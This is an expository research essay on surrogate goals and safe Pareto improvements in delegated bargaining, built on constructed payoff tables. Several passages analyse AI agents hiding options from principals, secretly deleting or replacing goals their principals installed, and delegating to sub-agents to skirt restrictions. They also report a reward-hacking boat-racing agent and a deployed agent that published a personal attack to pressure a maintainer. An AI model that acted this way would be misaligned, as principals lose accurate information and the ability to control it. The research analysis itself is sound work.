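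The constructed cases support opposite conclusions. The averages below assume that the commissions play the randomized equilibrium whenever they are left with a choice between demanding and refraining.

| What the parliaments overlooked | Default | Only DL and RL permitted | Armies forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sabotage | 0.75 | 1.00 | −8 |
| The joint venture | 4 | 1.00 | 4 |

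With a permitted list, the parliaments know that neither country can get less than 0, provided the list works as intended, but they do not know how much they are giving up. A ban on armies leaves the joint venture available, since the guards work for the oil company, but it sets no limit on how bad the outcome can be.

A parliament could try to weigh these risks. The permitted list raises each country's payoff by 0.25 on average if there is no joint venture to miss and lowers it by 3 if there is, so it is worth using only if the chance of an overlooked joint venture is below one in 13. The ban raises the payoff by 0.25 if there is no way to sabotage and lowers it by 8.75 if there is, so it is worth using only if the chance of overlooked sabotage is below one in 36. But the main attraction of a safe Pareto improvement was that nobody had to estimate probabilities, and the chance of having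 overlooked something is especially hard to estimate.

A permitted list also restricts the commission less than the table suggests. DL is a single action in the table, but in practice "send the leader to demand the desert" leaves open who travels with the leader, what they carry and what they do at night. If the leader's party includes engineers who know how to disable a pipeline, the commission can carry out sabotage as part of a permitted action, and the countries are back in the first case. To prevent this, the parliaments would have to list the permitted ways of carrying out each action, then the permitted ways of doing each of those, and so on.

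Software engineers face a version of this problem when they decide what an AI agent may do on their computers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) used interviews and a survey of software practitioners, and found that they care whether an action is allowed, whether it matches what they asked for, and whether they can undo it. The study recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user requested, and keep the limits in place when the agent changes its plan.

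The parliaments might instead describe a category. *Partial Awareness* (2018) shows that people can write a contract using a concept, such as "quantum computer", even if they cannot define it exactly. The contract can then cover things the parties could not have named. A ban on "hostile acts" would cover sabotage even if no member of parliament had ever thought of it. But somebody still has to decide what counts as hostile, and a commission might reasonably ask whether sending a leader to demand the desert counts too.

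A list that was complete when Bob wrote it may also have gaps a month later. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of AI agents that operate their users' online accounts, points out that it is hard to specify permitted conduct in advance because platforms redesign their interfaces, agents become more capable and new security holes appear.

### Why instructions have gaps

What economists call a *complete contingent contract* would avoid these problems. It specifies what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, so that the action that earns the agent the most is always the one the principal wants. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people rarely manage to write one. They cannot foresee every circumstance, and trying to foresee more may not be worth the effort. They also leave out terms that a court could not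 verify, and sometimes one party keeps quiet about a gap because raising it would reveal useful information. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers of AI systems have the same problem when they specify rewards. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The designers did not foresee that it could score well by circling the same few targets without finishing the race. Like sabotage in the first case, circling was an unforeseen action that turned out to be the best one under the terms they had set. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) also considers complete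 contracts infeasible for AI systems, because designers cannot list every situation and every possible output.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economic theory of agency costs to AI agents and finds that the principal can lose value even when the agent has no interests of its own. One reason is that nobody can write down the principal's objective completely, which the paper calls a "specification gap". Giving the agent wider rights to act saves the principal from reviewing its decisions, but it increases the loss from this gap because more actions can go wrong.

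Contracts between people work fairly well despite their gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to the laws, customs and shared expectations that supply the missing terms. If a human commission were ordered not to raise an army, most of its members would understand that parliament did not want them to blow up the neighbour's pipelines either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would like AI systems to be able to fill gaps in the same way.

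This approach is hard to apply to a surrogate goal. An employee who finds a gap in her instructions asks what her employer really wants, and Bob really wants to pay nothing to stop Alice burning money. An agent that reasoned this way would rightly see the $500 court order against destroying banknotes as a waste, but it would also ignore the threat to burn $100, and Alice would go back to advertising. Bob needs an agent that cares about the burning when it responds to a threat but not when it decides how to spend his money. The agent can't learn from ordinary custom where to draw that line, so Bob has to specify it.

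### What the agent has reason to keep quiet about

Bob could ask his agent which options he has overlooked. Whether the agent answers fully depends on what it stands to gain from his ignorance.

Auster and Pavoni study a principal who does not know all the available actions and an agent who does. The agent can reveal some of them before the principal decides what to permit, and she can permit only actions she knows about. In their model, the agent always prefers a somewhat higher action than the principal does. Suppose a purchasing manager decides how much to spend on a job. His ideal amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and only he will know what it is. His employer's ideal is always 20 less. Each one's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the amount spent and their own ideal.

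If the employer knew every product on the market, she would let the manager spend anything up to 60. Suppose instead that she knows of no product that costs between about 43 and 77. The manager then does best to tell her about the cheaper and more expensive products and hide the ones in between. She permits everything up to 43 and the product at 77, because otherwise he would have nothing suitable for a large job. By the model's formulas, her average loss is about a quarter higher than if she had known every product, and his is about two-thirds lower.

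The manager in this example makes an extreme option look acceptable by leaving out the moderate ones, without lying about any product. Auster and Pavoni report that survey data from roughly 1,400 Italian retail investors fit the prediction. Less knowledgeable investors received shorter menus of financial products, and the products on them seemed more extreme. If the principal uses a list of forbidden actions instead, the agent has no reason to reveal anything, because he can take any action she has not heard of.

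This matters for surrogate goals because the model depends on the principal and agent having different interests, and a surrogate goal deliberately makes their interests differ. Before Bob installs the goal, his agent has no reason to hide the possibility of a court order. Afterwards, the agent wants the order and knows that Bob would forbid it if he heard about it in time.

The two commissions in the sabotage case share their countries' interests, but even they might stay silent. If both commissions know about sabotage and each knows that the other does, they foresee a payoff of −8 and have a strong reason to warn their parliaments. If Aliceland's commission believes that it alone has thought of sabotage, it expects a payoff of 3 under the ban on armies and at most 2 without it, so it would rather let the instruction go through. Aliceland's parliament might even propose the ban for that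 reason.

In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) found a similar pattern when a buyer does not know how high or low a supplier's costs could be. If she is unaware only that costs might be very high, a high-cost supplier tells her, because otherwise she would never offer a price worth accepting. If she is unaware only that costs might be very low, no supplier tells her, because the news would make her suspect that she is overpaying, and so she misses information that would have saved her money.

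The principal also cannot learn much from the silence. A buyer who asks about a used car's accident history and gets no answer will suspect an accident. Francetich and Schipper note, citing earlier work by Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, that this inference fails when the listener has never thought of the question. Bobbesia's parliament has never thought of saboteurs, so it will not wonder why nobody has mentioned them.

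### Agents that commit, delegate or change themselves

The principal can also overlook things the agents could do to themselves or to each other before they play. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the agents cannot bind themselves further or pass the job on to anyone else, but most real negotiators, and many AI agents, can do at least one of these.

Extra commitments cause trouble if they are easier to make under the instruction than by default. Suppose a general can always call back an army, so neither commission could commit to staying in the desert by sending one. A head of state who vows on television to stay, however, cannot leave without disgrace. If the commissions send leaders instead, the one that arranges the vow first gets the desert, and the other country gets 0 instead of the 0.75 it could have expected. This happens even though the two payoff tables still match, because the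 instruction lets the commissions make a commitment that they could not make with armies.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld had to deal with this problem in a scheme that brings in an outside investor. Their example is a version of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. Both get 3 if both swerve and −9 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. In the scheme, the players announce their moves without making them. They then do something worth 6 in total and divide it so that each gets what the announced moves would have given them. If both announce "dare", their shares add up to −18, which leaves 24 for an investor who bought the right to it beforehand. In the randomized equilibrium each player dares one time in six, so both dare one time in 36 and the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds, on average. The players share the price the investor pays,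 so they are better off whatever they announce.

Suppose that one player can commit to daring before the sale, and that the investor finds out but the other player does not. Both players then dare in the same game one time in six instead of one time in 36, which raises the value of the right to 4. The committed player loses nothing by daring, since daring and swerving have the same average payoff against an opponent who dares one time in six. That player also collects half of the higher price. The other player's average payoff falls to 1.33, compared with 2.67 without any scheme. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that the players make no other commitments before the sale.

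An instruction can also fail when the agent delegates. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an AI agent with a task may do it alone, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, or pass it to another AI agent, possibly one it has never worked with. Suppose Aliceland's commission may not raise an army but hires a security firm, which recruits a militia. If the instruction restricts only the commission, the commission has technically complied. Bobbesia, which has no army, gets −5, which is worse than its payoff from a war. The conditional programs in Theorem 1 would not prevent this, because each program checks the other side's instruction and not what the other side's contractors do.

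The damage to Bob depends on what his agent tells a sub-agent it hires to deal with Alice. If the agent forgets to mention the surrogate goal, the sub-agent ignores threats to burn money, so Alice returns to advertising and Bob is no better off than he was without the goal. If the agent passes on the goal but leaves out the condition that it applies only to threats, the sub-agent may start paying performance artists to keep their banknotes, which would leave Bob worse off than if he had no surrogate goal.

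An agent that can edit its own goals might also undo Bob's work by deleting the surrogate goal or replacing it. If the agent deletes the goal and Alice notices, Bob only loses the benefit. A replacement can do more harm, because the agent chooses it without asking Bob. It will pick something that is worthless under its current goals, which may leave out things Bob values but never mentioned. For example, the agent might redirect Alice's threats to the old photographs in the back of the shop, which Bob would have paid more than $1,000 to keep.

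A ban on further changes would prevent this, but Baumann concedes that it could also block improvements that nobody has thought of yet. He thinks the problem might not arise for an agent that follows *updateless decision theory*, which means acting on whatever policy would have been best to adopt in advance. Such an agent would take surrogate threats seriously because doing so served its original goal, and it would have no added goal to delete. Bob would then rely on the agent to work out the right policy.

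### Responses with no counterpart

So far, the overlooked action has belonged to the game as a whole, but it may also be a reply to one kind of threat, with no equivalent reply to the other. Oesterheld and colleagues mention favourable advertising as an example.

In a constructed example, giving in to Alice still costs Bob $300, and her campaign would still cost him $1,000 in lost trade. But suppose his agent knows, as Bob does not, that $200 of favourable advertising would cut the lost trade to $400, bringing the total cost of the campaign to $600. By default, the agent then refuses if it thinks Alice is less than 50% likely to follow through. Bob, who doesn't know about the advertising option, has told the agent to count the burning of $100 as a loss of $1,000. The agent can't reduce that loss, so it refuses a surrogate threat only if it thinks Alice is less than 30% likely to follow through.

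If Alice follows through 40% of the time and the agent knows it, the results are as follows:

| | Threat to advertise | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Refuses | Gives in |
| Bob's average loss | $240 | $300 |
| Alice's average gain | −$40 | $300 |

Bob loses $60 more per threat than he would have without a surrogate goal, even though the bonfire is harmless to him. Alice would otherwise have lost money by threatening Bob, but now she has a strong reason to do it again. Bob could have avoided this by valuing the bonfire at $600, but only if he had known about the favourable advertising.

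The agent could also make the opposite mistake and copy its usual reply too literally. It might treat the bonfire like a campaign and buy $200 of favourable advertising to repair a reputation that nobody has attacked. In the experiments by Oesterheld and colleagues, the agents could only give in or refuse, so they could not make this mistake. The researchers note that an agent that could do more, such as write a message to the police, would need a further step to turn its reply to the default threat into a suitable reply to the surrogate one. Sometimes there may be no suitable reply. For example, the police might look into a firm's threat to spread false rumours, but they probably wouldn't look into its threat to burn its own cash.

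The target has three replies to one threat and two to the other, so no one-to-one matching exists and the safety argument's Assumption 2 does not apply. Third parties can also prevent a one-to-one matching. If a trade association would retaliate against anyone who ran a smear campaign against a member, Alice risks retaliation if she advertises but not if she burns money, which makes the surrogate easier to threaten than Bob intended.

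### Threats that hit both targets

Bob chose burned money because it has nothing to do with his reputation, but he may have overlooked an action that connects the two. Suppose Alice can film herself burning $100 outside his shop, say on camera that she would rather burn her money than spend it there, and post the video online. Suppose also that the video does as much damage to his business as the advertising campaign and costs her the same.

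Without the surrogate goal, Bob's agent would treat the film like any other hostile advertising. It would count the film as a $1,000 loss and refuse if it thought the chance that Alice would post it was below 30%. With the surrogate goal, the agent counts $1,000 for the lost trade and another $1,000 for the burned money, so it refuses only if the chance is below 15%. If the chance is 20%, the agent would have refused without the surrogate goal, and Bob would have lost $200 on average. With the surrogate goal, the agent gives in and Bob loses $300.

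He also gets none of the protection he wanted, because if the agent refuses and Alice goes ahead, his trade suffers as much as it would have from the campaign. Alice prefers the film to either a plain bonfire or a plain campaign because it gives her twice the leverage for the same $100.

### What deployed agents have done

AI agents already in use have taken actions that their principals did not expect. Anthropic (2026) describes a case that closely resembles Alice's threat. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a popular software library, rejected an autonomous agent's proposed change, and the agent published a personal attack to pressure the volunteer into accepting it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI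 incidents*, reported further cases in October that involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI classed two of the incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gathers 24 more from public documents, most of which its compilers believe occurred in real use. None of these reports concerns a surrogate goal, so they do not show how often one would fail. They are good evidence that the people who deploy agents do not foresee everything the agents will do and may take a long time to find out.

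### Losing the benefit or ending up worse off

If the surrogate goal fails to attract threats and Bob's agent otherwise behaves as before, Bob only misses out on the goal's benefit. This happens if Alice's share in an advertising firm makes campaigns cheap for her, if a sub-agent never learns of the goal, or if the agent deletes it.

He ends up worse off if the goal changes what his agent does in a situation where the default behaviour was better for him. The constructed figures for such cases are:

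| What the principal overlooked | Default | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, when the instruction forbids armies | 0.75 | −8 |
| The joint venture, when the instruction permits only DL and RL | 4 | 1.00 |
| The other side's hired militia, when the instruction forbids armies | 0.75 | −5 |
| Favourable advertising | −$240 | −$300 |
| The filmed bonfire | −$200 | −$300 |
| The court order | $0 | −$500 |

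The first three rows are payoffs in the Demand Game, and the rest are Bob's average results in dollars. The court order appears as it would if nobody were threatening him.

The two halves of the table show different kinds of loss. In the last three rows, Bob added a goal and left the agent's other options alone, so the most he can lose, compared with the default, is what the agent can hand over or spend. If it controls $500, it cannot waste $5,000 on court orders. The parliaments took options away from their commissions, which changed what each country could safely do to the other. Capping the commissions' budgets would not have helped much, since a few saboteurs cost far less than an army.

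## Whether the parties will adopt the instruction and keep to it

Even if Bob has overlooked no options, the surrogate goal may change how he and Alice behave before any bargaining starts. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare how the same agents would play with and without the instruction. Their argument does not cover a principal who picks a tougher agent because he knows that threats will no longer hurt him. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk likens this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks.

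### The bandits and the caravan

A story about bandits who ambush a merchant's caravan illustrates the objection. The caravan earns $10, and each side spends $1 on food. If the bandits leave the caravan alone, they can forage instead, so the merchant ends up with $9 and the bandits with nothing. If they attack and the caravan gives in, $2 worth of goods is trampled and the two sides split the rest, so each has $3 after food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys the goods and injures people on both sides, and each side gets −2. By default, the bandits attack and the caravan gives in.

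Now suppose that the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds just as it would to armed bandits. If it gives in, nothing gets trampled and each side gets 4. If it resists, the merchant keeps $9 and the bandits have spent $1 on food for nothing. The table gives the merchant's payoff first:

| | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Merchant orders the caravan to give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
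| **Merchant orders the caravan to resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Whatever the caravan's orders are, both sides do better if the bandits come unarmed. But the merchant can change the orders, and does better by having the caravan give in to armed bandits and resist unarmed ones. If the two sides choose at the same time, the bandits come unarmed, because this earns them 1 more whatever the orders are, and the merchant orders the caravan to resist. The bandits then get −1 instead of the 3 they got before.

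If the bandits could earn 1 by farming, they would give up banditry, and few people would mind. The outcome is worse if the other party does something useful. Suppose rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters take the bandits' place, with the same payoffs. While caravans pay, the rangers and the merchant each get 3. Once caravans stop paying, the rangers take up farming and get 1. The merchant would get −1 by travelling through the unguarded forest, so he stays at home and gets 0.

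Bandits who foresee the merchant's response will keep their weapons if they can publicly commit to doing so. The merchant then orders the caravan to give in, and the bandits get 3 instead of −1. The merchant also gets 3, although each side could have had 4.

### Toughness that nobody planned

Merchants might become tougher even if none of them meant to take advantage of the bandits. Suppose that many merchants and many bands of bandits meet at random, that each always follows the same strategy, and that successful strategies spread. In each period, a strategy's share of its population grows in proportion to e (about 2.72) raised to the power of its average payoff. If 1% of bands are unarmed and 1% of caravans resist at the start, the model gives these results:

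| Period | Unarmed bands | Caravans that resist | Bandits' average payoff | Merchants' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 60% | under 0.1% | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 11 | 99.8% | 36% | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 99.9% | 99% | −0.9 | 8.9 |

For ten periods the improvement seems to work perfectly. Resistance almost disappears because it does badly while most bandits are armed. Once nearly all the bandits are unarmed, resistance takes over within two periods. If farming is possible, the bandits then leave to farm. Early success with surrogate goals would therefore be weak evidence that they will keep working.

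Bob is in much the same position as the merchant. In a constructed example, he can buy a cautious agent, which gives in to 80% of threats, or a stubborn one, which gives in to 20%. Both agents treat the burning of $100 exactly as they would $100 of hostile advertising. Alice carries out half of the threats that the agent refuses.

| | Bob's average loss if Alice threatens to advertise | Bob's average loss if she threatens to burn money | Alice's average gain from either threat |
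|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | $340 | $240 | $230 |
| Stubborn agent | $460 | $60 | $20 |

Without the surrogate goal, Bob would buy the cautious agent. If he expects Alice to threaten to burn money, he saves $180 per threat by buying the stubborn one. Both agents have the surrogate goal, and Alice could inspect either to confirm that it takes threats to burn money seriously. But her average gain falls from $230 to $20 when Bob buys the stubborn agent. If she can convince him beforehand that she will only threaten to advertise, he will buy the cautious agent and her average gain will return to $230. He then loses $340, as he would have without the surrogate goal.

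The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two conditions that Alice might want Bob to meet before she switches. *Participation independence* requires his agent to bargain as it would have if Alice had refused to take part. The stubborn agent meets this condition because it gives in 20% of the time whether she burns money or advertises. *Foreknowledge independence* requires the agent to bargain as it would have if Bob had known all along that Alice would refuse. The stubborn agent doesn't meet this one, since Bob would have bought the cautious agent if he had known.

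Participation independence is easy to justify because Alice's bargaining position is no worse if she takes part than if she refuses. The center is less sure of the case for foreknowledge independence, although some researchers consider it important. One advantage is that it protects Bob from his own optimism. If he buys the stubborn agent and Alice advertises anyway, he loses $460 per threat instead of $340.

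### Promising not to become tougher

Defenders of surrogate goals reply that the bandits should have insisted on a better promise. The merchant promised that the caravan would treat unarmed bandits like armed ones, and a caravan with orders to resist everybody keeps that promise. The bandits should disarm only if the merchant promises to choose the orders that would be best if all bandits were armed, and to stick to them. Those orders would be to give in, so each side gets 4.

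A merchant who expects to make many journeys has a reason to keep this promise. Breaking it earns 9 instead of 4 on one journey. If the bandits then go back to using weapons permanently, the merchant gets 3 instead of 4 on every later journey. The merchant therefore gains from breaking the promise only if they expect to make fewer than five journeys after that one.

The bandits do have to notice that the merchant has broken it. This is easy in the story, where caravans never used to resist. Suppose instead that caravans resist one time in five by default and that a merchant quietly raises this to two in five. If the bandits accuse any merchant whose caravans resist at least ten times in 30 encounters, they will catch about 82% of the merchants who have raised their rate and wrongly accuse about 6% of the others. They also have to know that the default rate was one in five, and after years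 of unarmed robbery everyone may have forgotten it.

Both sides accept that the stronger promise would answer the objection, but they disagree about whether anyone can make it believable. Sceptics doubt that a merchant could work out what to do in a world without unarmed bandits, because the trade might have developed quite differently there. Bob could honestly say that he would have bought the stubborn agent anyway, and Alice would have no way to check. Advanced AI systems that can inspect each other might be better at making and checking such promises. But they might also invent surrogate goals without human help, which would make it less valuable to work out the details for them now.

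### Lawyers with something to lose

The problem does not arise if the agents' toughness is already fixed when the principals learn about the improvement. Suppose somebody suggests sending leaders instead of armies only after the two commissions have left for the desert talks with full authority to decide. If both parliaments can still agree to this substitution, it cannot affect which commissioners they appointed. Isolated dealings like this are the most favorable case for a safe Pareto improvement.

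Long-term plans are more of a problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk quotes Oesterheld's example of someone who will hand their resources to an AI in 20 years. If this person already knows that the AI will have a surrogate goal, that might influence many decisions before then, such as how to train the AI.

Bob can reduce the temptation by letting somebody else decide how tough to be. The human negotiator described earlier, for example, loses $30 of her $200 bonus if she gives in and $100 if Alice carries out either threat. If her contract also lets her choose the tactics, she chooses cautious ones whether Alice advertises or burns money, because they cost her $34 per threat on average and stubborn ones cost $46. Bob would now prefer stubborn tactics, but he no longer makes that choice.

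A contract like this is easier for Alice to check than a promise about what Bob would otherwise have done, because she can read how the negotiator is paid and work out which tactics would benefit the negotiator. However, Bob still chooses the negotiator, and he might pick someone who hates giving in so much that the money makes little difference. He could have a law firm, paid on the same terms, choose the negotiator, but he would still be choosing the firm. Alice has less reason to worry if the negotiator is a lawyer who has worked for Bob since before either of them had heard of surrogate goals.

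### Other reasons to decline

A party may turn down a safe improvement to influence later negotiations. If Alice does not know how much Bob minds conflict, Bob might refuse an arrangement that would benefit him, in order to appear hard to please and get a better offer next time. Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof that he would be better off under the arrangement covers only the current game.

Some parties may be unable or unwilling to take part openly. Competition law often forbids firms from agreeing to stop competing on price, since customers benefit from that competition. A person who makes or receives illegal threats may not want to sign a document that mentions the threats.

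This may partly explain why explicit surrogate goals are so hard to find among people, although lawyers and contracts have long existed. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests two historical precedents: single combat and "counting coup", in which Plains Indian warriors won honour by touching an enemy in battle. In both cases, a less destructive contest replaced some killing. But warriors in single combat had a strong reason to take it seriously because they risked their lives, whereas Bob loses nothing when Alice burns her money.

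### Whether the agent will keep the goal

An agent that can change its goals, or design a successor, may not keep the surrogate goal that Bob gave it. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with such a goal would not be *reflectively consistent*, meaning that it would want to change its goals after thinking about them. The AI in his example would realise that nobody would make the dreaded piece of paper if the AI did not care about it, so it would leave this concern out of its successor.

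Whether Bob's agent has the same motive depends on what Alice would do next. Suppose the cautious agent is considering what to do about its surrogate goal. It judges each option by its present values, under which a campaign and a bonfire are each a $1,000 loss. With Alice still carrying out half of the refused threats, its average losses per threat are:

| What the agent does | Loss by its present values |
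|---|---|
| Keeps the surrogate goal | $340 |
| Deletes it openly, so Alice goes back to advertising | $340 |
| Deletes it secretly, so its successor refuses every threat to burn money | $500 |
| Openly replaces it with a new surrogate, which Alice then threatens | $240 |

Openly deleting the goal gains the agent nothing, because Alice would go back to threatening something it minds just as much. Deletion is more attractive in Yudkowsky's example because the AI considers the paper worse than anything else that could happen. If Bob's agent counted the bonfire as a $2,000 loss and gave in as often as before, it would save $100 per threat by deleting the goal and facing the advertisement threat again. This is another reason to give the two threats equal weight.

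The replacement is a more serious temptation. It appeals to the agent for the same reason that the original surrogate goal appealed to Bob. If the agent gave in repeatedly, it would create the chain of surrogates described earlier.

As a further patch, Yudkowsky considered choosing an event that would happen at least once anyway, so that the AI could not prevent it merely by ceasing to care about it. The AI would have to care little enough about the event to spend only a small effort on preventing it. For Bob, however, choosing such an event conflicts with the earlier advice to choose something rare.

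Baumann thinks the problem is solvable, and suggests that the agent should also care about keeping its modified goals. On the figures above, it has to care about this more than about a gain of $100 per threat, so an agent that expects 50 threats has to value keeping those goals at more than $5,000. He also thinks a dormant goal would be safe from deletion until a threat activated it, because until then the agent has only its original goals, which the arrangement protects.

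The agent may also want to hide the surrogate goal, since nobody can threaten something they don't know the agent cares about. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the goal before adopting it, while the principal still wants everyone to know. Developers could avoid having to change an AI system's goals by building in the surrogate goal from the start.

Baumann's other answer is updateless decision theory, which, as described earlier, makes an added goal unnecessary. By its original values, the agent loses $340 per threat if it ignores threats to burn money, because Alice then advertises, and $240 if it takes them seriously. But an agent that compares policies will also notice that being stubborn would reduce the loss to $60 if Alice went on burning money. Updateless decision theory may therefore keep the agent from ignoring threats to burn money, but it gives Alice no assurance that the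 agent won't be tougher than before.

### Programs that renegotiate

A different design makes it easier to check what an agent would have done by default. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, each principal submits a program that can read the other's program. A *renegotiation program* contains a complete default program and a rule for replacing bad results. If both principals submit renegotiation programs, each program computes the result of running the two defaults against each other. If that result is wasteful and both rules give the same improvement, the programs carry out that improvement. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

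The paper's example is a meeting between two people, whom we can call Erin and Frank. Their AI assistants have to agree on one of three times:

| What the assistants pick | Erin's payoff | Frank's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They pick different slots, so there is no meeting | 0 | 0 |

Erin can submit a program that always picks Slot 1. Suppose Frank's program is either insistent, and always picks Slot 2, or flexible, and picks Slot 2 unless the other program always picks Slot 1, in which case it picks Slot 1 too. Erin gets 1 for certain by accepting Slot 2. If she insists on Slot 1, she gets 3 when Frank's program is flexible and nothing when it is insistent. She should therefore insist if she thinks the chance that his program is flexible is above one in three. If Frank reasons the same way about her, both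 may insist, and then they will never meet.

They could avoid this by adding a clause to their programs that selects Slot 3 whenever they fail to agree. Both would then get 1 instead of 0. The clause has no effect when one of them gives way.

Whether Erin wants the clause depends on how she expects Frank's program to respond to it. Suppose she thinks his program is equally likely to be flexible or insistent, and that 60% of insistent programs have a matching clause. Insisting on Slot 1 is then worth 1.5 to her without the clause and 1.8 with it. But some flexible programs might refuse both to give way to a program that has the clause and to renegotiate, in which case she would get 0 instead of 3. If one in five flexible programs did this, her gain of 0.3 would disappear.

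The paper assumes players are certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. When two programs don't agree on an improvement, each must respond to the other as it would have responded to the other's default. Under this assumption, adding the clause never makes Erin worse off. If players also prefer to renegotiate when they expect to do equally well either way, they will all use renegotiation programs, even if they are wrong about which program the other side will submit.

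A program could violate the assumption by accident. Taken literally, the paper's flexible program gives way only if the other program's text is "always Slot 1". If a renegotiation clause were added to that text, it would no longer match, and the flexible program would pick Slot 2 instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk is more concerned about deliberate violations. An agent might fear being exploited if it responded to every detail of another agent's program, so it might look only at whether the other agent uses safe Pareto improvements at all. It could then bargain harder against everyone who does.

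### A floor under the payoffs

Erin and Frank may still want different replacements for a failed meeting. If Erin proposes Slot 3 and Frank proposes tossing a coin between Slots 1 and 2, their rules do not match and they get nothing. In the paper's solution, each program announces a set of acceptable outcomes. If the sets overlap, an agreed procedure picks an outcome from the overlap for which no other outcome there is better for both players.

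Suppose Erin's program accepts any outcome that gives Frank no more than 1, and Frank's accepts any outcome that gives Erin no more than 1. Neither concedes what the other most wants. Both programs accept slot 3, so Erin and Frank each get 1.

The paper defines the *Pareto meet minimum* as the lowest payoff each player can get in any efficient outcome. Slots 1 and 2 are efficient, since no other outcome would improve on either for one player without hurting the other. Erin and Frank each get 1 in the slot that is worse for them, so the minimum is 1 for both. By Theorem 3, under certain conditions, each player is willing to use a program that secures at least this much when everyone uses one.

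Adding Slot 3 to her set can leave Erin worse off. Suppose she and Frank would otherwise have agreed on a lottery worth 1.5 to her and 0.8 to him. If she adds Slot 3, the procedure might choose it instead, and she would lose 0.5. Her program therefore checks what the result would have been without the addition. Here, it adds only outcomes that give her at least 1.5 and Frank exactly 1. If Frank's program accepts one of these, he gains and she is no worse off.

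The theorem requires Erin to be certain that Frank will not respond to these additions by withdrawing outcomes she would have liked. The argument for this is that her additions never raise his payoff above the floor unless he would have got more anyway, so he gains nothing extra by making her worse off.

The argument has a gap, because the fallback also makes insisting less risky. Without it, Frank does better to give way if he thinks Erin is less than one-third likely to give way herself. With it, insisting gets him 3 if she gives way and 1 if she does not, so it is never worse than giving way, which always gets him 1. If Erin would otherwise have got Slot 1, she could now get Slot 3 and receive 1 instead of 3. Her offer has the same effect on Frank as the unarmed bandits had on the merchant.

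The Center on Long-Term Risk now says that the algorithm needs reworking because it makes the offer unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The center proposes withholding the fallback from anyone who bargains harder because of it, so Frank would lose the protection by taking advantage of it. The center thinks this is probably straightforward but has not yet confirmed that it works formally.

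Even a repaired theorem would give some players little protection. In the Demand Game, if only one country raises an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. This outcome is efficient because the armed country can't do better than 5. The floor for each country is therefore −5. War gives each country −3, which is above that floor, so the theorem does not rule it out. If the parliaments could first exclude every outcome in which one country invades the other, the floor would rise to 0. For Bob, the floor is a loss of $300, the cost of giving in completely. A surrogate goal could spare him even that loss when the agent refuses, but renegotiation would also save Alice the $100 she would otherwise burn.

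Renegotiation programs satisfy participation independence because anyone can read the default program inside them. They may still violate foreknowledge independence. Erin might write a default that accepts only Slot 1 because she knows a fallback will be available, and Frank cannot read the program she would have written without that knowledge.

### Why the surrogate goal may have to come first

If a surrogate goal is in place before anyone decides how tough to be, the agent can take that goal into account when it decides. Suppose Bob installs the goal and then lets his agent choose between cautious and stubborn tactics. The agent minds the bonfire as much as the advertisements, so it expects to lose $340 per threat with cautious tactics and $460 with stubborn ones, and it chooses the cautious ones. If Bob makes the choice himself the day before he installs the goal, he expects to lose $240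 per threat with cautious tactics and $60 with stubborn ones, so he chooses the stubborn ones. The agent has the same surrogate goal in both cases, but Alice has good reason to prefer that the agent make the choice.

This is why the Center on Long-Term Risk suspects that a surrogate goal works only if it comes before other bargaining commitments. The order also matters for a problem Oesterheld has raised about the whole theory. A safe Pareto improvement is better than the default, but it is not clear why Bob should compare the surrogate goal only with the default when he could choose a third option, such as a pledge never to give in.

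In one of Oesterheld's answers, Bob first decides whether to adopt the surrogate goal and only then considers other commitments. If Alice switches to burning money, adopting the goal reduces his loss from $340 to $240 with cautious tactics and from $460 to $60 with stubborn ones. He can therefore adopt it and leave the choice of tactics to the agent, without knowing which it will choose. This does not prove that he should separate the decisions, since he may do better by considering everything together, but Alice could accept the procedure.

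Bob makes many decisions before he has an agent to make them for him. The company that trains the agent may influence how stubborn it is years before anyone gives it a surrogate goal. The center has not yet worked out which of these decisions would have to wait. If foreknowledge independence is necessary, developers would need to plan the order of their work much more carefully than if participation independence is enough.

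Acting late could also remove the other side's reason to take part, which the center calls *incentive lock-out*. Renegotiation programs assume that both sides commit at the same time. If Frank has already committed unconditionally to Slot 2, he cannot respond to any offer from Erin's program. The center reports from unpublished work that the main argument does not seem to depend on simultaneous commitment, but the center has not finished checking this.

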